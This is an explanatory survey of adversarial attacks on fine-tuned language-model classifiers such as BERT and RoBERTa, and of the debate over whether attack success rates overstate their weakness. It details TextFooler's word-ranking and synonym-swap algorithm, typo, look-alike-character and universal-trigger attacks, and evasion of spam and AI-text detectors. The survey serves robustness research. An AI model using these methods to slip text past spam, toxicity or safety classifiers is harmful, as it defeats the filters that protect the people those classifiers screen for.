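# Brittleness of fine-tuned language models under adversarial attack and imbalanced data

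## Fine-tuning, adversarial examples and imbalanced data explained

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Engineers build many text-sorting programs, such as spam filters, hate speech detectors and tools that assign billing codes to clinical notes, by training a language model further on labelled examples of the task. The resulting model usually scores well on test examples from the same source as the labelled examples. But it can be brittle, meaning that it fails badly when someone rewords an input to fool it or when an input is of a kind that was rare in the training data.

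### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The first stage, pretraining, needs no labels, because the answers are in the text itself. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described the Google model of that name, which became the standard subject of robustness experiments for years. They hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage and trained the network to guess them from the context on both sides, using about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. RoBERTa is a later model with the same design and a better training procedure. Newer families such as Pythia and Qwen process text from left to right and learn to predict the next token. Pretraining always produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights.

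A pretrained model ends in an output layer that scores every token in its vocabulary. To fine-tune the model as a classifier, the engineer replaces that layer with a much smaller one, the classification head, which has one output per label. BERT represents an input text as a vector C of 768 numbers. The head is a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each label, and the model's output is softmax(CWᵀ). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a task with three labels, the head adds 2,304 weights to the model's 110 million.

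Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −Σ yⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to label j, and yⱼ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. The terms for the other labels are zero, so the loss on one example is −log p(true label). This is about 0.11 if the model gave the true label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. Training minimises the average loss over all examples, so frequent labels influence the result more than rare ones.

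Devlin and colleagues trained all the weights in three passes over the labelled data. The method has changed little since. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion weights. They also replaced the output layer with a head and made three passes, using 20,000 examples per task.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each task needs its own complete copy of the network, which takes a lot of storage for large models. The most common way to reduce this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and added to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. If W₀ is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r very small. For a 768 by 768 matrix and r = 8, the number of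 trainable weights drops from 589,824 to 12,288. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model, and afterwards the engineer can add BA into W₀ so that the model runs as fast as before. LoRA loses little ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million weights for RoBERTa instead of 125 million, and the model averaged 87.2 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with a previously published 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

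A more drastic way to reduce training is to freeze the whole pretrained network and train only a head on top of its outputs. Prompting requires no training. The user describes the task in the input, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model answers in words. In 2021 Hu and colleagues noted that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, performed respectably when prompted but significantly better after fine-tuning.

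Full fine-tuning can overwrite anything the model learned in pretraining, while a frozen or prompted model keeps all of it, so a robustness finding about one method may not apply to another. "Standard fine-tuning" means fine-tuning with no added protection against adversarial examples or imbalanced data.

### What counts as an adversarial example

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example of an adversarial attack. A BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When an attack program changed "film" to "films", the model classified the sentence as positive.

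The formal definition has two conditions. Take a classifier f, an input x and its true label y. In the version of Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, an altered text x′ is a valid adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where Sim scores the similarity of two texts and ε is the lowest score the researcher accepts. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the much-used attack TextFooler, require instead that f(x′) differ from f(x). The two versions agree whenever the model got the original right. For Sim, most researchers run both texts through a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns each into a vector, and take the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Li and colleagues set ε at 0.84.

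The second condition is only an approximation, because the real requirement is that the correct answer stays the same, and a similarity score can only estimate that. The estimate is rarely a problem for images, because an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for anyone to see. Text can't be changed so gradually, since there is nothing halfway between "film" and "films". *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, identifies two difficulties: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and an attacker cannot take a gradient (the direction of change that most increases the loss) with respect to an input made of separate symbols. A reader or a spelling checker may also notice the edit, and a very small edit can reverse the meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example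 of deleting a negation.

Two different texts are never indistinguishable, so Morris and colleagues argue that researchers must specify which constraints an altered text has to meet. They propose four: the text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original at the character level, and not look tampered with. Which of these apply depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs clean grammar, while people who share pirated documents may not mind visible alterations. Howe and colleagues do not use a similarity score. Their attacks append 10 or 25 tokens, often gibberish, to the input, and they rely on the label staying the same. The design of two of their tasks guarantees this, and they checked it by hand on a sample of the others.

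### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which can guide an attack even though text is discrete. Howe and colleagues used a white-box attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends tokens to the input and improves them through repeated swaps. In each round, GCG computes gradients for the appended tokens, uses them to shortlist promising swaps, tries those swaps on the model and keeps the best one.

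A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which in Jin and colleagues' setting are the predicted label and a confidence score. The attacker can find which words the prediction depends on by deleting words one at a time and watching the score. This can take many queries. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news item in their data, and TextFooler needed only 317 on average against an unprotected BERT. An operator who hides confidence scores or limits queries makes this kind of attack harder.

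An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, so it may defeat a defence that stops only older attacks. The defender's knowledge of the attack also matters. Li and colleagues barred every defence in their comparison from using the attacker's list of synonyms, reasoning that a defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker chooses.

### Class imbalance and group imbalance

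Fine-tuned models can also fail without an attacker when their training data is imbalanced. Class imbalance means that one or more labels, the minority classes, have far fewer training examples than the rest. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) describes the degree of imbalance by the ratio ρ of majority to minority class size, but sets no cut-off because what counts as rare depends on the task. Some datasets have one large catch-all class and several much smaller ones. Others, such as those for clinical codes, have a few common labels and a long tail of labels with only a handful of examples each.

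Group imbalance is less visible. A group is a combination of a label and some other attribute of the text, and it can be rare even when every label is common. The usual example is MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided it into six groups by combining each of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word such as "never". Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combined entailment with a negation word. The people who wrote the pairs had tended to use negations for contradictions, so a model can do well on average by treating "never" as a sign of contradiction. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data without determining it, is called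 a spurious correlation.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate these problems with Bayes' theorem. They treat a text x as a core that really determines the label y, plus attributes a that do not, and write

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

The first factor is the legitimate evidence. Class imbalance distorts the last factor, the overall frequency of the label, while group imbalance and spurious correlations both distort the middle one. Telling those two apart in real data takes judgement. Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI as having imbalanced attributes but not a spurious correlation, although Sagawa and colleagues chose it to illustrate spurious correlation. Datasets can also have several problems at once. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, both classes and attributes are skewed,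 and the smallest group makes up 0.7% of the training data.

### The measures

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 messages, of which 50 are hateful, with these invented results:

| | Truly hateful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted hateful | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Predicted harmless | 30 | 940 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, here 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. A program that labelled every message harmless would reach 95%, because 950 of the 1,000 messages are harmless. Recall is the share of hateful messages that the model catches, here 20 of 50, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are actually hateful, here 20 of 30, or 67%.

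Unlike recall, precision depends on how common the class is. If the same classifier processed ten times as many harmless messages and made errors at the same rates, it would raise 100 false alarms instead of 10. Its precision would fall to 17%, while its recall would stay at 40%. A precision figure from a test set with an unrealistic share of hateful messages is therefore a poor guide to performance in use.

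The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For any class it equals twice the number of correct predictions divided by the sum of predicted and true cases, so the hateful class scores 40/80 = 0.50 and the harmless class 1,880/1,920 = 0.98. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores, 0.74 here, and it gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that some researchers use the same name for a different formula, in which they average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean. That gives 0.75 in this example, but the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Macro-F1 here means the average of class scores unless a source states otherwise.

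Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. The BERT model that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on MultiNLI was right on 82.5% of test pairs overall but 65.7% in its worst group. The gap persists in *UNMASK* (2026), which reports worst-group accuracies of 62.1% for BERT and 71.3% for RoBERTa after standard fine-tuning. Such figures can rest on few examples. The worst group in *UNMASK*, neutral pairs with a negation, has 87 members, so one pair changes a training run's score by more than a percentage point. Yang and colleagues also report that worst-group accuracy trades off against other measures, including precision on the worst class, so a gain in one may hide a loss in another.

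Two more measures are used for robustness to attacks. Attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally classified correctly that it gets wrong after the attack. Howe and colleagues insist on excluding inputs the model already got wrong, since those errors could reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. It is roughly the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. For BERT on news topics, Li and colleagues report 94.5% accuracy before the attack and a 79.6% success rate for TextFooler, which implies about 19.3% accuracy under attack, close to the 19.1% they measured.

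Both attack measures can mislead when classes are imbalanced. Suppose that only people sending hateful messages attack the classifier in the table, and that they disguise all 20 of the hateful messages it used to catch. Accuracy under attack is still 94%, and the attack success rate over all 960 correctly classified messages is about 2%, but recall on hateful messages has dropped to zero.

### The views in dispute

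Jin and colleagues see these failures as general and serious, since small changes of wording defeated every type of model they tried. However, Morris and colleagues and *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) both argue that published attacks overstate the weakness because their similarity thresholds are too loose. Another view is that rare cases deserve more attention than attacks, because they occur in ordinary use and are often the reason for building the classifier. Some hope that larger models will make the issue obsolete. Howe and colleagues found that size alone did not reliably protect fine-tuned classifiers, but their largest model had 14 billion weights, and much more capable models have appeared since.

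## The case that small wording changes defeat fine-tuned models

The case rests on experiments in which researchers take a classifier that scores around 90% on its test set and use a program to swap a few words in each test item for near-synonyms. The classifier usually gets few of the altered items right. The best-known such program is TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, which researchers still use as a standard test. It is a black-box attack, so anyone who can submit text to a classifier and see a confidence score could run it.

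### How TextFooler works

TextFooler first ranks the words by how far deleting each one lowers the model's score for the correct label. For a text X with correct label Y, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the model's score for Y. If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word further up the ranking. It leaves out function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would wreck the grammar.

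It then takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. Collect up to 50 candidate synonyms. These are the words whose vectors lie closest to the original word's, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, in a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms.
2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard any that pushes the sentence-similarity score below a threshold.
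4. Query the model with the versions that are left. If any of them flips the label, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word.

One of the paper's examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The paper prints only the original and final versions, so the scores below are invented. Suppose the network gives "negative" a score of 0.95, and deleting "contrived" lowers this to 0.70, while deleting "characters" lowers it only to 0.94. "Contrived" then has an importance of 0.25 and goes near the top of the list. Replacing it with "engineered" lowers the score to 0.78, which is not enough to flip the label, so TextFooler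 keeps the change and tries another word. "Totally" becomes "fully", and the score drops to 0.61. When "situations" becomes "circumstances", the score falls below 0.5 and the network labels the review positive. TextFooler has changed three of the twelve words, and the review still reads as negative, though "engineered" is slightly milder than "contrived".

### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues tested five classification tasks and two entailment tasks, MultiNLI and the similar SNLI. For each task they trained BERT and two older networks, then attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test items. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent. On three of the tasks they also ran a random control, which replaces the same share of words but picks them at random instead of by importance.

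| Task (average words attacked) | Before | After TextFooler | After random control | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, one-sentence film reviews (20) | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 | 16.7 |
| IMDB, full film reviews (215) | 90.9 | 13.6 | | 6.1 |
| Yelp, business reviews (152) | 97.0 | 6.6 | | 13.9 |
| AG's News, news topics (43) | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 | 22.0 |
| Fake news detection (885) | 97.8 | 19.3 | | 11.7 |
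| SNLI, entailment (8) | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 | 18.5 |
| MultiNLI, entailment (11) | 85.1 | 9.6 | | 15.2 |

On IMDB, TextFooler changed about 13 words in a 215-word review, and on SNLI it changed one or two words out of eight. The accuracies after the attack are far below chance, which is 50% for film reviews. This is possible because TextFooler tests new wordings until the model makes an error or there are no words left to replace.

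BERT resisted the attack better than the older networks. On IMDB, the attack cut the LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3%, changing fewer words than it did against BERT and using about 670 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for BERT. Pretraining seems to have added some robustness, but not enough to stop an attacker who can make a thousand queries per review.

The random control is needed because changing a fifth of the words in a text might confuse any classifier. When the words were picked at random, BERT kept most of its accuracy on all three tasks, so most of the loss under attack comes from targeting particular words. Because TextFooler still chose the most harmful synonym for each random word, careless rewording by ordinary users should lower accuracy by less than the table shows.

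Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested fixed edits instead of searching for ones that would fool the model. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect spam text messages, then altered a small set of spam messages by, for example, writing "netw0rk" for "network", adding spaces and ending with "Thanks for your time." None of the edits changed the model's classification from spam to harmless. This is somewhat reassuring for operators whose users have no reason to deceive the model, but less so for operators of spam filters, since spammers can also search for edits that work.

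Jin and colleagues had native English speakers check whether the correct answers had stayed the same in 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered SNLI items. The judges labelled a shuffled mix of originals and altered versions, and their labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time on the reviews and 85% on SNLI. Grammar ratings dropped by about 0.2 on a five-point scale. If every disagreement on SNLI marked an invalid attack, excluding those attacks would raise BERT's accuracy after the attack from 4% to only about 17%.

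Jin and colleagues also list their program's typical mistakes. It replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other", and it can replace "kid" with "girl", which changes the correct answer in an entailment task. Critics, including Morris and colleagues, think such mistakes are much more common than the human checks indicate.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether an attack on one model works on another. They gave the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to the two older networks, which classified 84% and 85% of them correctly, only about five points below their usual accuracy. This suggests that the rewording preserved the sentiment of most reviews, since otherwise the older networks should have failed as well. The SNLI results are less reassuring, because the older networks scored only 58% and 55%, down from around 85%. They may share BERT's weaknesses, or the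 rewording may have changed the correct answer for many of the pairs.

### Other ways of altering a text

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes each attack as a combination of a goal, a set of permitted edits, a search method and constraints on the result. Many attacks differ in only one of these components.

TextFooler takes its synonyms from a fixed list that ignores context, so it can replace "shows" with "testify". Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, instead used a BERT without fine-tuning to generate words that fit the sentence. They left the target word in place because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", the model could just as well generate "dog". For sentiment tasks they also used a dictionary to remove antonyms, since opposites fit the same contexts. On IMDB the attack cut a fine-tuned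 BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, and it needed 454 queries per review, less than half as many as TextFooler. On fake news it cut accuracy to 15.5% by changing only about ten words in an article of 885.

Typo attacks slightly change how words are spelled. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses four such changes and one word swap. It turns "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly", choosing whichever hurts the model most. The classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every misspelled word as the same unknown word, so a typo could hide a key word from the model while people still read it easily. TextBugger succeeded on every IMDB review it tried against Amazon's and Microsoft's 2018 sentiment services. The companies replied that they would fix the problem.

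BERT and its successors do not have that exact weakness, because they split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that they know. But those pieces can represent the word poorly. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that when an attacker replaced letters with look-alike characters, the altered words produced 3.4 times as many pieces in BERT, 4.0 times as many in RoBERTa and 4.1 times as many in DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. The attack worked even though none of the three models used an unknown-word symbol.

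A trigger phrase is a fixed string of words that an attacker can add to any input. Wallace and colleagues (2019) introduced a method that uses a model's gradients to find words that push many different inputs towards the same wrong label. Finding the phrase requires access to the model's weights, but anyone can then reuse it without querying the model. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated this on a sentiment classifier. Putting "sucks lifeless lifeless" in front of positive film reviews cut its accuracy on them from 91% to 9%. That phrase is itself an insult, so a human reader might hesitate too. Wallace and colleagues' trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is stronger evidence because it expresses no opinion and still turned positive predictions negative.

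Jia and Liang attacked question-answering systems in 2017 by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. The sentence resembles an answer to the question but does not answer it. The original passage stays the same, so the attack avoids the problem of imperfect synonyms.

Attackers may not need confidence scores either. *LBA* (2026) describes a synonym attack that uses only the predicted label and works within a fixed query limit, so hiding the scores would not prevent it.

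### Repetitions on newer models and in other languages

Most of the early results concern the original BERT. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) repeated the TextFooler experiment on newer encoders (BERT is also an encoder) and attacked entire test sets instead of samples. The table shows the accuracy of models with standard fine-tuning before and after the attack.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 |
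|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment of film-review sentences | 91.5 → 6.6 | 93.8 → 7.8 | 95.2 → 8.6 |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same | 84.4 → 2.3 | 87.0 → 6.1 | 87.9 → 3.0 |
| SciTail, entailment | 92.8 → 44.5 | 93.6 → 42.8 | 95.5 → 47.0 |

On SST2, DeBERTa-v3 is almost four points more accurate than BERT before the attack and only two points more accurate after it. The accuracy of BGE-M3, a newer encoder with 567 million weights, fell from 93.4% to 6.6%. These results are strong evidence that the original result was not specific to one model or one sample. They are weaker evidence about whether the altered texts are fair, because Wang and Lin ran TextFooler with a public software library's default settings and did not set stricter standards for synonyms.

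In the same experiments, accuracy fell less on some datasets. The models kept nearly half of their accuracy on SciTail. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 58.0% on one multiple-choice test of common sense and from 59.9% to 48.2% on another. TextFooler made 12 to 16 queries per item on those two tests, so it probably had few words it could change.

The damage also depends on how much rewording the attack allows. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) replaced TextFooler's ranking with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered versions of a text, combines the ones closest to fooling the model, adds random new replacements and repeats. On one-sentence film reviews, it cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while two earlier word-replacement attacks left it at 36.5% and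 59.8%. On AG's News, however, BERT's accuracy was still 73.2%. TextFooler had reduced it to 12.5% on that dataset, but changed 22% of the words, compared with 12% for the genetic algorithm. Some replacements in the 2026 experiments also changed facts, for example by swapping one Australian city for another.

Results from specialised classifiers vary too. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler succeeded on 67% of the items it attacked against a BERT model fine-tuned to detect gender bias. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests a detector of AI-written text that is built on ModernBERT, a recent encoder. After training on altered texts, the detector handled simple typos well but caught only about half of the paraphrased AI-written texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *WADBERT* (2026) reports that a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests kept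 63% to 84% accuracy under attacks that included TextFooler and BERT-Attack. These figures may overstate the attacks' success, because swapping words in a web request can stop the request from working.

Outside English, the results are broadly similar but depend more on the model. *destroR* (2025) reports that a word-level attack lowered the macro-F1 of BanglaBERT, fine-tuned for sentiment in Bangla, by 37% to 40%. It also notes that some replacements may have changed the meaning.

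Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, fine-tuned five models to classify the sentiment of Arabic tweets. One of their attacks adds diacritics, vowel marks that were absent from the training tweets. AraBERT's score fell from 94% to 2% under this attack, while MARBERT's fell only from 99% to 94%. Replacing letters with similar-looking ones left AraBERT at 0% and MARBERT at 86%. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT benefits from its pretraining on messy tweets in several dialects. If they are right, some of this brittleness comes from a model's pretraining data and is not inherent to fine-tuned encoders.

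Their most dramatic result is harder to accept. Automatic paraphrasing cut the accuracy of the five models by an average of 76 percentage points, to between 11% and 28%. But all five models received the same paraphrases, and nobody had searched for ones that would fool a particular model. With two labels, a model with no information about the sentiment would still be right about half the time. Scores this far below 50% suggest that many of the paraphrases reversed the sentiment, or that the test set was unrepresentative in some other way.

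### A 2025 study with no successful attacks on RoBERTa

One recent result seems to contradict this. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, presented at the language-processing conference RANLP, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) report a 0% attack success rate for RoBERTa under BERT-Attack and for Flan-T5, a Google model that answers in words, under TextFooler. By contrast, TextFooler turned 45 of BERT's 48 correct answers into wrong ones. They conclude that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are remarkably resilient.

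The setup is a more likely explanation. The RoBERTa figure comes from 20 items, and the model got 13 of them wrong before any attack, so BERT-Attack had only seven left to attack. Zero successes in seven attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. But the small sample cannot explain the whole gap. If the true rate were above 90%, as in Wang and Lin's experiments with TextFooler, seven straight failures would be almost impossible.

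The low starting accuracy is probably the bigger problem. BERT began at 48% on a two-label sentiment task, no better than guessing, whereas Wang and Lin's fine-tuned BERT scored 91.5% on sentences from the same collection. RoBERTa's starting accuracy is 35% in one of the paper's tables and 20% in another. These scores look like those of models that had never learned the task, and Gidatkar and colleagues list their reliance on pretrained models as a limitation.

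An untrained classification head could produce both of their findings. If its scores for the two labels are nearly tied, almost any change of wording will flip the answer, as happened with BERT. If it gives the same answer to everything, it will be right on the few items where that answer is correct, and substituting synonyms won't change its answer. They also tested the models on different tasks, BERT on sentiment and RoBERTa on question answering. When Wang and Lin fine-tuned both models on the same sentiment data and ran the same attack on the full test set, RoBERTa lost 92% of its correct answers.

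## The case that published attacks overstate the weakness

An attack exposes an error only if the correct answer stays the same. In a positive film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's answer changed from positive to negative. TextFooler counted this as a success, but negative is a reasonable answer for the new sentence. If many published successes are like this one, attack success rates of 80% or 90% reflect changes in the text's meaning as much as weaknesses in the models.

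### Four constraints on a fair attack

Morris and colleagues, who found the motorbike example, illustrate their four constraints with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The semantics constraint rules out changing "summer's" to "winter's", the grammaticality constraint rules out "Shall I compares thee", and the overlap constraint rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's". The non-suspicion constraint rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

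Designers of synonym attacks generally try to meet all four constraints. Only the semantics constraint bears on whether the model has made an error, and only indirectly. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the correct answer. One of the attacks that Singh and colleagues compared replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday" in a news item, which made the item false but did not change its topic.

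### Ratings of meaning

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks from each dataset and showed each original and altered text side by side to ten crowd workers. The workers rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an older program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. An automatic grammar check found extra errors in half of TextFooler's texts. Workers who saw a shuffled mix of real and altered film reviews could tell which were which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

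Human judges in earlier studies had rated the attacks more favorably, and Morris and colleagues think this is partly because of how the questions were worded. People asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words matter.

Next they built a stricter version of TextFooler. It uses the same search but requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between each original word and its replacement, and 0.98 between the original and altered texts. It also rejects changes that introduce new grammatical errors. They set both thresholds at the points where people in further surveys agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The table shows the results against fine-tuned BERT models. They didn't collect meaning ratings for the two entailment tasks.

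| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, TextFooler (%) | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Attack success, stricter version (%) | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | | |
| Meaning rating, stricter version | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | | |

A better search would not have helped the stricter version of the attack much. A genetic algorithm that used about 160 times as many queries raised its success rate on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

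Strict thresholds also throw out good synonyms, so fair attacks may succeed more often than 5% to 15% of the time. When Morris and colleagues dropped the word-similarity threshold and kept the other two checks, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87%, so that threshold accounts for most of the fall in success rate. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. Most readers would probably accept this as a fair attack, but the stricter version of TextFooler failed on this review.

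Hauser, Meng and colleagues make the objection in its most sweeping form in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks by four programs, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, do not preserve meaning. They showed crowd workers single replacements with a few words of context, and for TextFooler the workers at least somewhat agreed that 24% of them preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable, and estimate the valid share as

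P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable replacements. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a 1.4% chance. The average for TextFooler comes to about 4%.

The formula assumes that each replacement's quality is independent of the others'. Hauser and colleagues concede that this is false but expect the true share of valid attacks to be even lower. It could also be much higher. If, in an extreme case, all the replacements were good in 24% of the texts and all were bad in the rest, then 24% of the attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. Requiring every word to pass is also harsh, since an attack on a long review can still be valid with one clumsy synonym.

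Hauser and colleagues' other finding doesn't depend on this estimate. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps. When they made TextFooler compare every version with the original, at the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG's News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

### Whether people still give the original label

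A text can lose some of its meaning and still have the same correct label, so asking people for the label is the more direct test. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) did this with 378 participants, nine word-replacement attacks and over 3,000 short reviews. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. Because people also misread some originals, the alterations account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error.

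Participants correctly labelled only 55.4% of the texts altered by two attack programs, BAE and CLARE, which is little better than guessing. They correctly labelled 71.1% of BERT-Attack's texts and 85.9% of TextFooler's, and the TextFooler figure is not significantly different from the one for unaltered reviews. However, they suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered reviews.

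Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked whether people could write better attacks than programs could. They had 43 crowd workers try to fool a fine-tuned RoBERTa by editing IMDB film reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they saw the model's response after every change. They were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews.

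| Attacker | Flipped the model's answer (%) | Of those, kept the sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2 | 86 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a valid success rate of about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. The second column is somewhat inflated because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating fell exactly in the middle of the scale. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all of TextFooler's successes are invalid.

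One of their reviews shows how both findings can be true. The reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". This reverses the meaning of the phrase, so a judge of single replacements should reject it. But the rest of the review was hostile, and raters gave the altered version the most negative score possible, so RoBERTa made a real error when it classified the review as positive.

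The objection is therefore stronger for short texts and entailment than for long reviews, where many words indicate the same sentiment. Changing one word in an entailment pair can easily change the correct answer, so TextFooler's near-total success on SNLI and MultiNLI deserves more suspicion than its success on IMDB.

### AdvGLUE, an attempt to keep only valid examples

Another response to the objection is to have people remove the bad examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a test set, AdvGLUE, from five GLUE tasks and 14 ways of producing difficult examples. These include word replacement, typos, changes of sentence structure, distracting additions and questions written by people. The examples that programs had generated by rewording a text went through three steps:

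1. Wang and colleagues generated examples against three fine-tuned models (a BERT, a RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTas) and kept only those that fooled all three.
2. They discarded word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For changes of sentence structure, they kept the examples most similar to the originals.
3. Five trained crowd workers labelled each remaining example. It stayed in only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

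Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either change the meaning or mislead people. Their appendix does not support this. It shows that, for the five word-level attacks, most of the examples removed were removed before anyone had read them. The table gives average percentages for those attacks. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of examples that the workers rejected out of those they saw.

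| Task | Removed automatically | Removed by workers | Kept | Rejected of those seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 77.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 53 |
| MultiNLI, entailment | 80.8 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 71 |
| RTE, entailment | 77.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 58 |
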